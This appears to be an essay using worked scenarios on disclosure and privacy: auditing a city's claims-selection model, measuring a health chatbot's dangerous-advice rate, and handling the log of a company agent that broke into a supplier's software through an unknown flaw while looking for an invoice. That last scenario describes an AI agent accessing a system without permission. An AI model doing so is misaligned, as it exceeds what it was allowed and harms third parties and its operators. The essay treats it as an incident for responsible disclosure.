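A city uses a model to pick 6,000 of its 60,000 yearly benefit claims for checking, and residents suspect that it selects immigrants disproportionately. To test this, outsiders need to know how many claims from each group the model picks and how often the checks find nothing wrong. They don't need names, but counts for small groups could still identify claimants. If the city splits the 6,000 claims by 40 districts, five age bands and six nationalities, it gets 1,200 groups with an average of five claims each, and withholding groups of fewer than ten would hide most of them. Separate tables for district, age and nationality would average 150, 1,200 and 1,000 claims per group.

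A dishonest claimant might benefit from knowing the exact scoring rules, but not the error rates. The city should therefore publish a register entry and the separate tables every year. It should also let vetted researchers examine individual claims for patterns that the tables don't show, such as a high error rate among immigrant women in one district. It could release the scoring rules a year after it replaces the model. Claimants should be able to see their own records without waiting for any of these steps.

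Suppose a company's consumer chatbot has 400,000 conversations about health each week, and doctors want to know how often its advice is dangerous. The conversations are intimate, and removing names would not make them anonymous. Publishing some of them would also show users how to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The company can answer the doctors' question by publishing a rate instead of the conversations. If clinicians read 2,000 conversations at random and find dangerous advice in 30, the rate is 1.5%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 2%. At 1.5%, about 6,000 conversations a week would contain dangerous advice, which is a serious problem.

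The doctors may not trust the company's count, so a few outside clinicians should regrade part of the sample on the company's premises. The company can also write invented questions that produce the same mistakes, and publish them with the chatbot's answers after repairing any weakness they reveal. Anyone could then test the chatbot with these questions, which is more useful than reading a stranger's medical history. The company should never release the real conversations more fully unless the user knowingly agrees and nobody else is recognisable.

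**An agent that found a live security flaw.** A haulage company's agent is checking invoices. While looking for a missing one, it gets into a supplier's booking software through a previously unknown flaw. 300 other companies use the same software. The first purpose of sharing the log is to get the flaw repaired, and the second is to warn others who run similar agents. The transcript contains a few employees' names and two working passwords, but the unrepaired flaw is the greatest danger.

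The haulage company should stop the agent and privately send the software's maker the technical details the same day. It should also tell the supplier and have the two passwords cancelled. It can publish the root of a hash tree that covers the transcript, so that it can later show the transcript hasn't been altered. Within a week it can announce that its agent entered another company's system without permission, when this happened and how long staff took to notice. None of this helps an attacker as long as the announcement doesn't identify the software.

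Thirty days after the repair, the company can publish excerpts that show how the agent went from a missing invoice to a break-in, leaving out names, passwords and the steps that made the attack work. If the maker hasn't repaired the flaw after 90 days, or attackers start using it sooner, the other 300 customers need to know which software is affected and how to protect themselves.
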